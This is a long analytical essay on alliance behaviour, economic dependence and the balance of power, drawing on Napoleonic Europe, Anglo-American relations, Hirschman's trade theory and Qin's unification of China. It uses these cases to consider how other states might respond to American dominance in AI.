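Napoleon's army collapsed in Russia at the end of 1812, but most of his German allies raised new armies for him instead of deserting that winter. This suggests they had not been waiting only for a sign of weakness. Gill, in *Five Things to Know … about the Confederation of the Rhine armies*, counts more than 90,000 Confederation troops on the French side in 1813. About 7,000 changed sides in the field, perhaps a tenth of those under arms that autumn. The troops of Baden and Hesse-Darmstadt refused to change sides and insisted on formally surrendering.

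Heraldica dates the departures. The two Mecklenburg duchies, in the north near the advancing Russians, left in the spring. Bavaria signed the Treaty of Ried with Austria on October 8, about a week before the battle of Leipzig, in which the coalition decisively beat Napoleon. Württemberg left on November 2, after the battle, and Baden followed later that month. Gill calls the collapse "a political consequence of military defeat". The Bavarian general Wrede sped up the collapse by threatening former allies with invasion.

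Bavaria's situation changed between the winter and October because Austria joined the coalition in August and had an army on the Bavarian border. Austria also offered to guarantee Bavaria's independence and compensate it for any land it gave back, so Bavaria could leave the losing side without losing what it had gained from Napoleon.

Both mistreatment and military odds could affect when an ally changes sides. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a German king values his position at 10 if he stays with Napoleon and Napoleon wins, and at 2 if he stays and Napoleon loses. If he changes sides, he gets 8 if the coalition wins and 0 if Napoleon wins. He should leave once Napoleon's chance of winning falls below 37.5 percent. If years of requisitions and broken promises have reduced the value of a French victory from 10 to 7, he should leave earlier, once that chance falls below about 46 percent.

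The Austrian guarantee matters even more in this example. Without it, a coalition victory might be worth only 4 to a king who changed sides, and a well-treated king would stay until Napoleon's chance of winning fell below about 17 percent. Bad treatment makes allies quicker to leave, but they may only complain as long as the leader looks likely to win.

### Whether Napoleon created the coalition that beat him

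Russia, Prussia, Austria, Britain and Spain, rather than the southern German states, did most of the fighting that defeated Napoleon. Four of the five had at some point tried to live with French dominance. Schroeder and Schweller argue that he drove them into opposition by attacking states that were willing to go along with him.

Schweller thinks the coalition against Napoleon, which had twice as many troops as France by February 1814, would never have formed if he had left his allies and neutral states alone. Spain was his ally when he removed its royal family in 1808 and put his brother on the throne, which started a war that tied down French armies for six years. In 1807, Prussia's foreign minister, Karl von Hardenberg, proposed an alliance of Prussia, Russia and France against Britain. Napoleon refused, took a third of Prussia's territory and nearly half its subjects, and kept garrisons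 there until it paid an indemnity whose size he left open. Russia became his ally that same year, and he invaded it in 1812. Schweller compares Napoleon to Hitler, who attacked the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States when both would have preferred to stay out.

The rival explanation is that the other powers had long wanted to resist and were waiting for better odds. The political scientists Richard Rosecrance and Chih-Cheng Lo, whose argument Whiteneck summarises, found that European states balanced against Napoleon only after his defeat in Russia. Prussia fits this explanation well. Despite years of French occupation, it sent troops with Napoleon in 1812 and changed sides only in early 1813, after he had lost his main army. His treatment of Prussia had not suddenly worsened that winter, so the change in the odds better explains the timing.

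Military odds do not explain Russia's break from its alliance with Napoleon well. The break followed a change in his conduct, when he was close to the height of his power. James traces it to Napoleon's annexation of the north German coast, to which Tsar Alexander objected. Oldenburg, which Napoleon had just taken, belonged to Alexander's relatives. At the end of 1810 Alexander opened Russian ports to neutral ships and banned French goods, although the military odds had not moved in his favour.

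The two explanations overlap. Even if Prussia and Austria moved because France had become weaker, France was weaker because of a defeat that resulted from Napoleon's decision to invade an ally.

Both causes influenced Austria's decision in 1813. Its foreign minister, Klemens von Metternich, spent the summer offering to mediate on terms that would have taken away much of Napoleon's influence in Germany and Poland but left France larger than before the wars. Austria could not have made such demands in 1811. Napoleon refused, and Austria declared war in August. Some historians doubt that Metternich expected or wanted him to accept. If the offer was sincere, even a weakened Napoleon could have kept Austria out of the coalition by making concessions.

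Britain also complicates the argument that Napoleon made his own enemies, because it was at war with France for 22 years and never tried to join it. Britain gave France's opponents £9.5 million in subsidies from 1793 to 1802 and £23.25 million over the next ten years. Without Britain, states that Napoleon mistreated would have had less help when they turned on him. Whiteneck thinks continental states accepted British leadership partly because Britain did not threaten their territory. Rosecrance and Lo reckon that Britain, Russia and the other threatened states together had far greater resources than France. European states therefore ended up on the side with more resources, as Germany's opponents did in both world wars.

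### Britain gives way to the United States

British Guiana and Venezuela had argued over their border for decades when the American secretary of state, Richard Olney, intervened in July 1895. He demanded that Britain submit to arbitration and declared that the United States was "practically sovereign" on the American continent. Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, rejected the claim. In December President Grover Cleveland told Congress that an American commission should fix the border and that the United States should resist any British attempt to take land beyond it.

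In January 1896 the British cabinet decided to negotiate, even though the British fleet was far larger than the American navy, which had commissioned its first modern battleships only in 1895. Britain accepted the American claim to a say in the dispute, but in 1899 the arbitrators gave Britain about 90 percent of the disputed land.

Britain made a larger concession over the canal planned across Central America. An 1850 treaty barred Britain and the United States from controlling or fortifying such a canal alone. In 1900 Britain agreed that the United States could build and run one but not fortify it. The US Senate wanted more, and a second treaty, signed in November 1901, dropped the ban on fortification. In return, the United States promised that ships of all nations could use the canal on equal terms.

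Britain and the United States then sent the dispute over the Alaska-Canada border to a tribunal of three Americans, two Canadians and one Englishman, Lord Alverstone. President Theodore Roosevelt let the British know that he would impose the border himself if the tribunal failed. In October 1903 Alverstone sided with the Americans on the main question, and the Canadian members refused to sign. From late 1904 the Admiralty cut back its squadrons in the Americas, and by 1906 the last British garrisons had left the Canadian naval bases at Halifax and Esquimalt.

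During these years the United States was pulling ahead in manufacturing but not in warship tonnage. The manufacturing shares below are estimates by the economic historian Paul Bairoch, and the tonnages appear in Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987).

| | Britain | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world manufacturing, 1880 | 22.9% | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| Share of world manufacturing, 1900 | 18.5% | 23.6% | 13.2% |
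| Share of world manufacturing, 1913 | 13.6% | 32.0% | 14.8% |
| Warship tonnage, 1900 | 1,065,000 | 333,000 | 285,000 |
| Warship tonnage, 1910 | 2,174,000 | 824,000 | 964,000 |

In 1900 Britain still had more than three times the warship tonnage of the United States, but its ministers were already making concessions because of the power they expected the United States to gain. Lord Selborne, who headed the Admiralty, wrote in 1901 that the Americans could easily afford to build a navy as large as Britain's and then a larger one. Salisbury wrote the following year that Britain might have kept the United States to a manageable size by intervening in its civil war, but that it would not get such a chance again.

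### Why Britain did not resist

The German threat is the most familiar explanation. Germany had a smaller economy than the United States, but it had a formidable army and was building a battle fleet a day's sail from the English coast. Britain needed its ships at home, so it settled its quarrels elsewhere. This accounts well for the withdrawals after 1904 but less well for the decision of January 1896, because Germany passed the first of its big naval laws only in 1898. Britain's main naval rivals during the Venezuela crisis were France and Russia, although a public quarrel with Germany over South Africa that month added to Britain's sense that it had too many opponents.

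Distance helped too. An American army could not easily reach Britain, but it could march into Canada, and the Admiralty came to doubt that it could prevent such an invasion. The threat to a valuable possession gave Britain a reason to make concessions, and because of the distance, it could give way in the Americas without endangering its own survival. A similar concession to Germany in the Low Countries would have been far more dangerous.

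Britain and the United States also shared a language and many political institutions, and people in both countries wrote warmly about Anglo-Saxon kinship. These ties probably made a settlement easier to defend in public, but they did not stop Cleveland from making his threat or many Americans from cheering it. Most of them already existed when the two countries went to war in 1812 and nearly did so again in 1861. Some scholars reply that Britain had since become more democratic, having widened the vote in 1867 and 1884, so that each public now saw the other as a fellow democracy. That may explain the growing warmth after 1896 better than it explains the first concession.

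Britain's lack of means to oppose the United States is a stronger explanation. No European power would have joined Britain in a war to preserve the British position in the Caribbean. Britain could have raided American ports and blocked trade, but its own factories and consumers needed American cotton and grain. It was also fighting an expensive war in South Africa from October 1899 to May 1902, during the canal negotiations.

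American conduct fits this record only if restraint means limited demands, because Olney's note and Roosevelt's threats were harsh. The United States did not try to take Canada or expel Britain from its Caribbean colonies. Each dispute ended in a settlement Britain could accept, and no larger demand followed, so Britain's concessions brought it some security. Napoleon, by contrast, made larger demands of Prussia after it settled with him, and concessions to him often only weakened the state that made them.

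The United States was much less restrained with countries that could not resist. It took Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines from Spain after the war of 1898. In November 1903 American warships stopped Colombia from landing troops to suppress a revolt in Panama, and Washington immediately recognised the new state and obtained the canal zone from it. Colombia had a serious grievance but no ally willing to act on it, and it accepted $25 million in compensation in the 1920s. Bad conduct does not produce a coalition if its victims are weak and the states able to help them have been treated well enough to stay out.

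### Accommodation rather than bandwagoning

Britain accommodated the United States but did not form an alliance with it, fight on its side or receive a share of its conquests. Britain was also still the greater naval power, so it was the weaker state only in the Americas.

Britain's conduct in the Caribbean could be called bandwagoning under one of Walt's later formulations, which Schweller quotes. Under that formulation, a bandwagoner makes asymmetrical concessions to the dominant power and "accepts a subordinate role", and Britain did both. But Walt thought the most important sign was a willingness to support or tolerate illegitimate acts by a dominant *ally*, and the United States was not Britain's ally. When the two finally fought on the same side, in 1917, the United States joined Britain's war. The German states came much closer to bandwagoning, since they supplied Napoleon with armies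 and received land and titles from him.

### Separating conduct from power

Ministers' private papers are the most useful evidence, because they show what a government feared before anyone knew the outcome. Selborne and Salisbury wrote about American resources and hardly relied on American good intentions. In January 1907 Eyre Crowe, an official at the British Foreign Office, reviewed German policy and listed many instances of bullying. But he argued that Germany's intentions might not matter, since a state with both the strongest army and the strongest navy would endanger everyone whether it planned to or not. His memorandum therefore supports an explanation based on power and nearness at least as much as one based on conduct.

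Timing can also help distinguish the effects of conduct and power when the two change at different times. Alexander turned against Napoleon while France was still very strong, after Napoleon had annexed lands that mattered to Alexander, which suggests he was responding to conduct. Prussia turned against Napoleon only after France had weakened, although France's treatment of Prussia had changed little, so power seems the better explanation there. Comparing Britain's responses to Germany and the United States is less informative, because the two countries differed in their distance from Britain as well as their behaviour. A better comparison would need two equally distant powers of similar strength, only one of which made escalating demands, and such pairs are rare.

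For AI, the shutdown of Anthropic's two best models in June 2026 comes close to a change in conduct without a change in power, because the order did not widen the American lead in chips or models. If governments that relied on the withdrawn models then moved money to other suppliers, while similar governments that did not use them carried on as before, American conduct would be the likelier cause. If both groups moved money only when a new American model widened the lead, power would be the likelier cause. However, a cut-off also shows governments what the leader could have done to them all along, so a government that diversifies afterwards may be reacting to the order itself or to the power it revealed.

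## Whether economic dependence turns into political alignment

A leader can also gain influence over states that depend on trading with it, even if it neither threatens them nor treats them especially well. The economist Albert Hirschman explained how in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Other economists ignored the book for decades, according to *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, but it has since become the starting point for research on how states use trade to gain power.

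### The power to stop trade

Any government can close its borders to a partner's goods. Hirschman argued that this power gives it influence if the partner has more to lose. How much the partner would lose depends on what it gains from the trade and on how long and painful the search for other buyers or suppliers would be.

Suppose a small country has a national income of 50 and a large one has 1,000, and each sells the other goods worth 10 a year. These sales are half of the small country's exports and 5 percent of the large one's. If the trade stops, each country loses a net 3 a year until it finds replacements, which is 6 percent of the small country's income and 0.3 percent of the large one's. If the small country needs three years to adjust and the large one needs one, their total losses are 18 percent and 0.3 percent of a year's income. The small country would therefore do better to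 accept a demand that cost it 10 percent of a year's income than to lose the trade, but not a demand that cost it 30 percent.

The large country can increase its influence by paying more for the same goods. If it pays 1 more each year, the small country's annual benefit rises from 3 to 4, and its loss from a three-year break rises from 18 to 24 percent of a year's income. This costs the large country 0.1 percent of its own income each year. A second buyer would reduce the large country's influence. If it cut the small country's adjustment time to one year, the loss at the original prices would fall to 6 percent.

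Hirschman also thought that trade changes politics inside the smaller country. Industries that depend on the larger country's market will press their own government to stay on good terms with it, often without any threat from the larger country.

### Germany and south-eastern Europe

Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany, which was short of foreign currency and settled much of its trade through clearing agreements. Under a typical agreement, a German firm that bought Bulgarian tobacco paid reichsmarks into an account in Berlin. Bulgaria's central bank paid the exporter in Bulgarian currency and received a claim on the Berlin account. Bulgaria could spend that claim only on German goods, so each sale to Germany committed it to a later purchase. Germany often paid above world prices and delivered its own goods late, so its partners built up large unspent claims, which gave them another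 reason not to quarrel with it.

By 1938 Germany took 59 percent of Bulgaria's exports and supplied 52 percent of its imports. Bulgaria accounted for only 1 to 1.5 percent of Germany's trade. The export shares below are rounded and include sales to Austria, which Germany annexed that year.

| State | Exports going to Germany, 1938 | Territorial aims | Alignment by April 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 59% | Recover lost land | Joined the Axis in March 1941 |
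| Hungary | about 40% | Recover lost land | Joined the Axis in November 1940 |
| Yugoslavia | about 40% | Keep its borders | Joined on March 25, 1941; after a coup two days later, Germany invaded |
| Greece | about 40% | Keep its borders | Fought Italy, then Germany |
| Turkey | about 40% | Keep its borders | Allied with Britain and France in 1939 but stayed out of the war |
| Romania | about 25% | Keep its borders | Joined the Axis in November 1940 |

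Four of these states sold Germany about the same share of their exports but ended up in very different positions. Territorial aims explain more of the pattern than export dependence does. Bulgaria and Hungary wanted land back and received some with German help, as Schweller's theory would predict. Romania depended on Germany least but joined the Axis soon after France, one of its protectors, collapsed and three neighbours took parts of its territory. Greece and Turkey could hope for help from the British navy.

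Trade did have some political influence, even when it didn't lead to an alliance. Yugoslavia lost much of its Italian market when it joined the League of Nations' sanctions against Italy in 1935. Germany bought more Yugoslav goods, and in the following years Yugoslavia drifted away from its old ally France. But the economic historian Alan Milward argued that Germany's partners did fairly well out of the clearing system, and that Hirschman had exaggerated German domination.

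### Hawaii's sugar

Hawaii's economic dependence on the United States ended in annexation. A treaty signed in 1875 let Hawaiian sugar enter the United States free of duty. In return, Hawaii promised not to lease a port to any other power or offer anyone else the same trading terms. The duty of roughly 2 cents a pound on other foreign sugar raised American prices, and Hawaiian planters could sell at those prices without paying it. Their exports grew about tenfold by 1890, to some 250 million pounds of sugar, nearly all of it sold to the United States. At 2 cents a pound, the exemption was worth about $5 million a year to a kingdom of 90,000 people.

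When the treaty came up for renewal, the United States also asked for exclusive use of Pearl Harbor as a naval station, which King Kalākaua resisted. In July 1887 an armed group with close ties to the planters and merchants forced him to accept a constitution that stripped him of most of his power. The new cabinet agreed to the American terms that autumn. The United States did not have to carry out a threat, because people in Hawaii who profited from the treaty had taken control of the government.

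The McKinley Tariff of 1890 then removed the duty on all foreign raw sugar and paid American growers a bounty of 2 cents a pound. Hawaii could still sell its sugar, but it had lost its advantage over Cuba and other producers. The price of Hawaiian sugar fell from about $100 to $60 a ton, a drop almost exactly equal to the old duty. In January 1893, while American sailors and marines were ashore, a group made up mostly of American and European residents overthrew Queen Liliʻuokalani and asked to join the United States.

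Sugar only partly explains what followed. Some planters opposed annexation because American law would end the contract labour they relied on. President Cleveland withdrew the first annexation treaty, and in 1894 Congress restored the sugar duty, and with it Hawaii's advantage. The United States annexed the islands only in 1898, during a war with Spain that made a Pacific naval base look more valuable. More than 21,000 people had signed petitions against annexation the year before. Economic dependence had produced support for annexation among a small, powerful group, but most Native Hawaiians remained opposed.

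### Serbia finds other buyers

Before 1906 Austria-Hungary took between 80 and 90 percent of Serbia's exports, a larger share than Germany took from any state in the table. In a secret treaty of 1881, Serbia's ruler had promised not to make political agreements with other governments without Austrian consent. But after army officers murdered King Alexander in 1903, the new dynasty favored Russia, even though Serbia depended on the Austrian market as much as before.

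In 1905 Serbia negotiated a customs union with Bulgaria and considered buying French artillery instead of guns from the Austrian firm Škoda. Austria-Hungary closed its border to Serbian livestock in early 1906, and a full customs war followed that summer. Hungarian landowners welcomed it because they competed with Serbian pig farmers.

Serbia bought the French guns anyway, partly with a French loan that also helped pay for railways. Exporters sent goods down the Danube or through the Ottoman port of Salonika. They also slaughtered more animals in Serbia, since meat was easier to ship long distances than live pigs. Germany, Austria-Hungary's ally, became a leading customer. By 1907 Serbia's total exports were higher than in 1905, and by the end of the dispute Austria-Hungary's share had fallen to roughly 30 percent.

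Hirschman's theory can account for this, because Austria-Hungary could hurt Serbia more easily than it could isolate it. Other countries wanted Serbia's meat and grain, and France was willing to lend. The share of Serbia's exports that went to Austria-Hungary didn't show how quickly Serbia could replace its main buyer. In March 1909 Serbia did give way to Austria-Hungary over the annexation of Bosnia, but by then Austria-Hungary was threatening war and Russia had declined to fight.

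### Trade with China and votes at the United Nations

Three cases cannot show how often dependence changes a state's politics. Researchers have looked for a broader pattern in the UN General Assembly, where nearly every state votes on the same resolutions. Flores-Macías and Kreps (2013) compared the votes of African and Latin American countries with China's from 1992 to 2006, using human rights resolutions because China's position on these had hardly changed. *Foreign policy and trade* (The Journalist's Resource) reports that a 1 percent increase in trade with China was associated with a 0.02 percent convergence in positions, so even a doubling of trade would bring a country only 1 or 2 percent closer. The effect was larger where trade with China mattered more to the partner. Flores-Macías and Kreps caution that the votes are not binding, so a government may lose little by voting with China.

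*Power Plays and Balancing Acts* (Carmody, Dasandi and Mikhaylov, 2020) examines how the positions of 50 African states at the UN General Assembly changed between 1971 and 2013 as China's share of each state's trade rose. When that share rose by ten percentage points, a state voted with China on about 2 percent more of the human rights resolutions, but there was no clear effect across all resolutions. On resolutions where China and the United States voted differently, the state sided with China about 4 percentage points less often. Its leaders' annual speeches to the Assembly also moved towards the American position.

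Carmody and colleagues think African governments were playing China and the United States off against each other. In this account, the governments shared China's dislike of foreign criticism over human rights but used their growing trade with China to win more attention from Washington. That would be hedging, and it suggests that a state can become more dependent on one power while moving politically towards its rival. The explanation is plausible, but we cannot tell the motive from the votes. The main model also controls for lasting differences between countries, but only roughly for changes that affected all of them, such as the end of the Cold War.

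Other studies find effects on particular issues. *Buying Influence?* (Kastner 2016) links dependence on Chinese trade to a greater willingness to recognise China as a market economy, a status that makes it harder to impose anti-dumping duties on its goods. *Do China's Foreign Economic Ties Lead to Influence Abroad?* (Wang, Pearson and Kastner 2023) finds that countries with closer economic ties to China criticised it less over Hong Kong and Xinjiang, but that the effect varied considerably. A government risks much less by staying silent than by joining an alliance, so these results are little help in predicting which side a country would take in a serious conflict.

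### Whether trade changes politics or politics changes trade

Votes and trade could move together because friendly governments trade more. *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* (Fan, Wo and Xiang, 2025) uses a language model to compile 833,485 political events between pairs of countries since 1950 and scores each relationship from hostile to friendly. It estimates that a lasting improvement in relations of one standard deviation, about as large as the deterioration between the United States and China around 2018, raises trade by 22 percent in the long run. It finds little evidence that changes in trade affect political relations.

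By the 0.02 percent estimate, 22 percent more trade would be associated with votes converging by about 0.4 percent. If relations improved enough to raise trade that much, the improvement could easily shift votes by 0.4 percent too. The association could therefore appear even if trade didn't influence votes.

Kleinman, Liu and Redding (2020), in *International Friends and Enemies*, tried to solve this problem by looking for changes in dependence that politics had not caused. They measured dependence by how much a country's income rises when its partner becomes more productive. China's economy grew rapidly after its domestic reforms of 1978, which made some countries much more dependent on it than others. Among 119 countries between 1980 and 2010, those whose dependence on China rose by one standard deviation more also moved 0.26 standard deviations further towards China's voting record. When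 they used only the part of the increase due to China's own growth, the estimated effect roughly doubled.

The other test used the falling cost of air freight. Cheaper flights helped pairs of countries with a roundabout sea route between them more than pairs whose ships could sail almost directly, whether or not their governments were friendly. In this test, a one-standard-deviation increase in dependence moved votes 0.094 standard deviations closer together. The effect looks real but small. In the first estimate for China, changes in dependence accounted for less than 5 percent of the variation in how far countries moved.

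Fan and colleagues also used transport costs but reached a different conclusion. This may be because they studied how trade affects the whole relationship between two governments, including disputes and sanctions, and a government can change its UN votes without changing much else. The studies also measure economic ties differently. Kleinman and colleagues found that the volume of trade with China predicted realignment poorly once they accounted for how much a country's income depended on China. Hirschman would have expected this, since a country that could easily sell its goods elsewhere can trade a lot without being vulnerable.

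There is also evidence that the United States uses its own market to influence votes. Ten seats on the UN Security Council rotate among temporary members, largely by region, so a country's turn has little to do with its trade. Chen and Wu (2026), in *The Geoeconomics of Imports*, compared countries that won a seat with candidates that never did. Listed American companies bought 16 percent more from a country when it joined the Council, an increase of about $100 million a year. Other rich countries did not increase their purchases, and the American increase was largest for states that were neither close friends nor firm opponents of the United States.

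Countries with larger increases voted more often with the United States, although Chen and Wu cannot rule out that Washington was rewarding votes it already expected. Either way, the increases went to governments whose support was uncertain. These results are compatible with Walt's finding that foreign aid rarely gave donors much leverage, because winning a vote on a resolution is much easier than controlling an ally.

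### Control of a hub

Trade shares can also miss dependence on network hubs, which matters greatly for AI. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that global networks tend to develop a few hubs through which most traffic passes. A state with legal authority over a hub can gather information from its traffic (the "panopticon effect") and exclude others from the network (the "chokepoint effect"), but it needs suitable laws and agencies to do either.

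International payments are their best-known example. Banks arrange most cross-border transfers through SWIFT, a messaging system based in Belgium, and many of the payments are in dollars and pass through American banks. When the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and restored sanctions, SWIFT suspended Iranian banks even though European governments wanted trade to continue. Britain, France and Germany set up their own payment channel, INSTEX, which completed one transaction, for medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023. European companies did not want to risk their access to the American market by trading with Iran.

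Hirschman's small country could see its dependence in its trade figures, but trade figures would understate dependence on another country's AI. A Brazilian bank might buy software from a Brazilian firm whose product sends every request to an American model. The sale would count as domestic, but an order from the US government could still stop the product from working. If the requests pass through American companies' computers, the US government may also be able to demand the data.

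The economists Ernest Liu and David Yang estimate how much pressure each country could exert by disrupting trade. China has more of this power than its economic size would suggest, and the United States has less (Harvard Gazette, *When global trade is about more than money*, 2025). American control of chips, models and cloud computing could make up for some of that weakness. In *International Power* (2025), Liu and Yang also find that countries build up such power when relations worsen, to prepare for future disputes. Governments that fear a dispute with Washington might likewise try to gain control of something the United States needs before the dispute starts.

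### How AI differs from sugar and grain

A model supplier can cut off its customers within days, as the American withdrawal of June 2026 showed. Austria-Hungary's border closure, by contrast, hurt Serbian farmers over months, and Hawaiian planters had about half a year between the passage of the McKinley Tariff and the end of the sugar duty. A country also cannot stockpile future answers from a model that runs abroad the way it can stockpile grain. A country that lost access would therefore suffer most of the disruption before it could adjust, unless it had already prepared a replacement.

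How long the disruption lasts depends on the layer. For many office tasks, a firm could switch to an open-weight model fairly quickly, much as Serbia found new buyers for its meat. But a state that needed hundreds of thousands of new chips would be in a position closer to Hawaii's, because no other seller could supply them on similar terms.

Cutting off chip deliveries could give the United States more leverage than cutting off its AI models, even if it did less harm at first, provided the United States could credibly threaten to keep the cut-off in place for years. Suppose losing American models would cost a country 2 percent of its income a year, and it could replace them in six months. It would lose about 1 percent of a year's income in total. Losing chip deliveries might cost it only 0.5 percent in the first year, because installed chips would keep running, but 1.5 percent in the second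 and 3 percent in the third as those chips became outdated, for a total of 5 percent over three years.

Another difference from AI is that Bulgarian, Hawaiian and Serbian producers mainly needed a foreign buyer, whereas most countries need the United States as a seller of AI. This probably changes who lobbies. Hawaiian sugar planters were few, rich and certain to lose if the American market closed. AI users are spread across the economy, and each may lose only a little from using a worse model. Some domestic companies would gain from a break with the United States. A French AI developer, for example, could pick up customers if American models were no longer available.

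American suppliers could still have local defenders. Wong (2023) describes how the promise of Chinese trade and investment has given politicians and companies in many countries a stake in avoiding tension with Beijing. Companies that host American data centres, resell cloud services or build products on American models could have a similar stake in avoiding tension with Washington. Their influence would probably be greatest in countries that host large data centres and have no AI developer of their own. Ministers there might avoid a dispute with Washington simply because prominent local employers had asked them to.

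Dependence might also push some countries away. Kleinman and colleagues found that in about 30 percent of country pairs, growth in one country slightly reduced the other's income, often because the two competed for the same customers. AI could have this effect on countries whose workers sell services that American models can perform. India buys American AI but also exports software and office services, and those exports could fall as the models improve. If political alignment depends more on income than on the volume of purchases, the Indian government might grow less friendly to Washington even as Indian firms bought more American AI.

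In 1890, Hawaii's planters suffered because everyone else received the access that had been theirs alone. This suggests that a leader can also lose influence by extending a privilege to others. If a government made political concessions in exchange for early or plentiful AI, and the United States later sold the same products freely to that government's competitors, the government would lose part of what it gained. It would then have less reason to honor its concessions, although leaving the arrangement might still be expensive.

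Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that capable middle powers such as South Korea, Singapore and India delay commitments and keep access to several suppliers because they fear being locked into one country's technology.

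## Whether a lopsided distribution of power ends balancing

A state can keep several suppliers, as Tran describes, only until one leader gets so far ahead that no other country has anything to supply. Waltz expected other states to restore a balance sooner or later, whereas Fiammenghi's security curve implies that they stop trying once the leader's power passes a certain point. Both claims concern decades or centuries, so long historical records test them better than single crises do.

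### Eight systems outside modern Europe

Most of what scholars believe about the balance of power comes from European history since about 1500 and from the world wars. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects eight case studies from other places and periods. They cover Assyria and its neighbours from 900 to 600 BC, the Greek cities and Persia, Rome (in two chapters), ancient India, the Chinese states before 221 BC, East Asia from 1300 to 1900, and the Americas from 1400 to 1800.

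The editors asked whether power was normally divided among two or more comparable states. They also asked whether states tried to stop a potential conqueror by forming alliances, building up their own strength or copying its methods. Looking at attempts as well as outcomes is fair to Waltz, since states might have resisted and lost.

They define hegemony as one state's effective control of another's foreign policy. They call a whole system hierarchical if one state dominates most of it politically and militarily. Rome's system therefore counts as hierarchical, even though the Parthian Empire and many German tribes stayed outside Rome's control.

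They define balancing more narrowly than Walt does. A state balances only if it acts to check the power that might dominate the whole system, and a state that joins that power against a local rival is bandwagoning. Lauer could have recorded such an alliance as balancing.

Kaufman and colleagues write that the outcome in these cases "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". Familiar problems hampered resistance. States hoped that others would do the resisting, or preferred to take land from their neighbours. When several powers were ambitious, few governments could be sure which one to fear.

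Domination was most likely when a leader could govern what it conquered, so that each gain made it stronger, and when no new great power arrived from outside. In Europe, Russia and later the United States did arrive from outside. The modern system already covers the whole world, so no outside power can appear to help against an AI leader. It is less clear that each gain would make an AI leader stronger. A company that wins foreign customers can spend the revenue on its next model, but it can't tax or conscript those customers as an empire could.

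Eight cases can't show how often one state comes to dominate, although a wider survey in the same project found that systems with several great powers have often given way to dominance by one. The editors answer that Waltz's claim covers every age, so the choice of cases hardly matters and one clear exception would refute it. That is a good argument against Waltz, but it doesn't show how likely dominance is in a new case. A defender of Waltz could also say that hegemony only postpones a balance. Assyria dominated the Middle East for more than a century before Babylon and the Medes destroyed it between 614 and 609 BC, but by then it had annexed many of the states that a balance was supposed to protect.

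### How Qin broke the leagues against it

For about three centuries after 656 BC, the states of ancient China behaved much as Waltz would expect. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), Hui lists five that sought domination: Chu, Qi, Jin, Wu and Wei. Opposing alliances, overexpansion or internal quarrels brought down each of them.

Qin, on the western edge, had been one of the weaker great powers. From 356 BC its rulers appointed officials on merit, gave land to registered men and taxed them heavily, and introduced universal conscription. Qin started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers before these reforms and 51 of the 95 after them.

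Ministers and travelling diplomats in the other states argued over how to respond to Qin. Some urged *hezong*, a league of the weaker states against Qin. Others urged *lianheng*, alignment with Qin, which Qin promoted to divide its opponents. The strategist Zhang Yi assured Qin's king that a league was impractical because "even blood brothers fight over money".

The other six states largely proved him right. They fought one another in 27 of the 95 wars, and Qin often attacked while they were busy. At first, Qin was not obviously the main danger. Qi was the leading power from 341 BC, and Qin caught up with it only in 288 BC. Qin then steered the states that wanted a league into opposing Qi, which an alliance crushed in 284 BC. By the time Qin was clearly the greatest threat, years of war had weakened most of the states that might have stopped it.

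Bribes and false promises broke up much of the remaining opposition. In 312 BC Chu and Qi, the two strongest states, were allies. Qin offered Chu's king 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon Qi. He did, but Qin gave him only six *li*. Chu attacked Qin twice in revenge while Qi stayed out of the war. Chu lost both campaigns, along with 600 *li* of its own land. During a long war with Zhao, Qin bribed Zhao officials to have a capable general dismissed, and then won a crushing victory in 260 BC.

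Qin started 51 wars, and other states formed alliances in response only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances. The other three beat Qin, but not badly enough to stop its rise.

By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory in the system, and Hui thinks the other six states combined could no longer match it. Fiammenghi would place Qin beyond his upper threshold. Yet in 247 BC a league under a single Wei general drove Qin's army back to the Yellow River. Qin then bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king dismissed him, and the league dissolved. A coalition that seemed too weak could evidently still win under good command, at least for a time.

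The philosopher Han Fei, who lived through these decades, thought neither policy was safe. He wrote that states that submitted to Qin kept losing territory, while states that tried to rescue others exhausted their own armies.

| State | Conduct towards Qin | Conquered |
|---|---|---|
| Han | Gave up land without fighting | 230 BC |
| Zhao | Made peace in 279 BC while Qin attacked Chu; fought when Qin attacked it in 262 BC | 228 BC |
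| Wei | Gave up land without fighting, but supplied the general who led the league of 247 BC | 225 BC |
| Chu | Left its alliance with Qi in 312 BC for a promise of land | 223 BC |
| Yan | Too weak and remote to do much | 222 BC |
| Qi | Withdrew into isolation after its defeat in 284 BC | 221 BC |

Qin spared none of the rival states, so concessions at best delayed conquest. Distance from Qin probably explains the order of conquest better than how each state behaved toward it, since Han bordered Qin and Qi was on the far coast. Rebellion brought down the empire in 206 BC, but the Han dynasty soon rebuilt it, and no balance of independent states replaced it at that point.

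The leagues against Qin mostly failed while the six states together were still strong enough to defeat it. Qin's overwhelming lead was therefore more a result of weak balancing than its original cause. For a coalition against the American lead in AI, quarrels among the likely members and separate offers to each may be as great an obstacle as the size of that lead.

Qin's victims also knew how to copy its reforms, some of which they had pioneered. But by the time they most needed to copy them, all except Zhao had lost too much land and too many soldiers to do so. Similarly, the governments that grow most anxious about depending on American AI may be those least able to build their own. The comparison is limited, because Qin killed captured troops in large numbers to stop its enemies from recovering, whereas an AI supplier has a commercial interest in prosperous customers.

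### Leading armies and leading navies

European history gives Waltz more support. In a 2005 article, Jack Levy and William Thompson studied alliances among Europe's great powers from 1495 to the end of the twentieth century. They measured power on land, mainly by the size of armies, and checked whether other great powers had allied against the state with the largest share. Coalitions became much more likely once that share reached about a third, the figure that Fiammenghi borrowed for his lower threshold. Great powers did not systematically ally against a leading land power with a smaller share.

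Levy and Thompson (2007) report in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* that great powers, by contrast, did not balance against sea powers that came comparably close to dominating the global system. *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, their 2010 article, defines the global leader as the state with the largest share of naval strength, a position that Britain and then the United States held for most of the past three centuries. As naval power became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller, while alliances with the leader became more frequent and larger. Alliances with the leader also outnumbered those against it.

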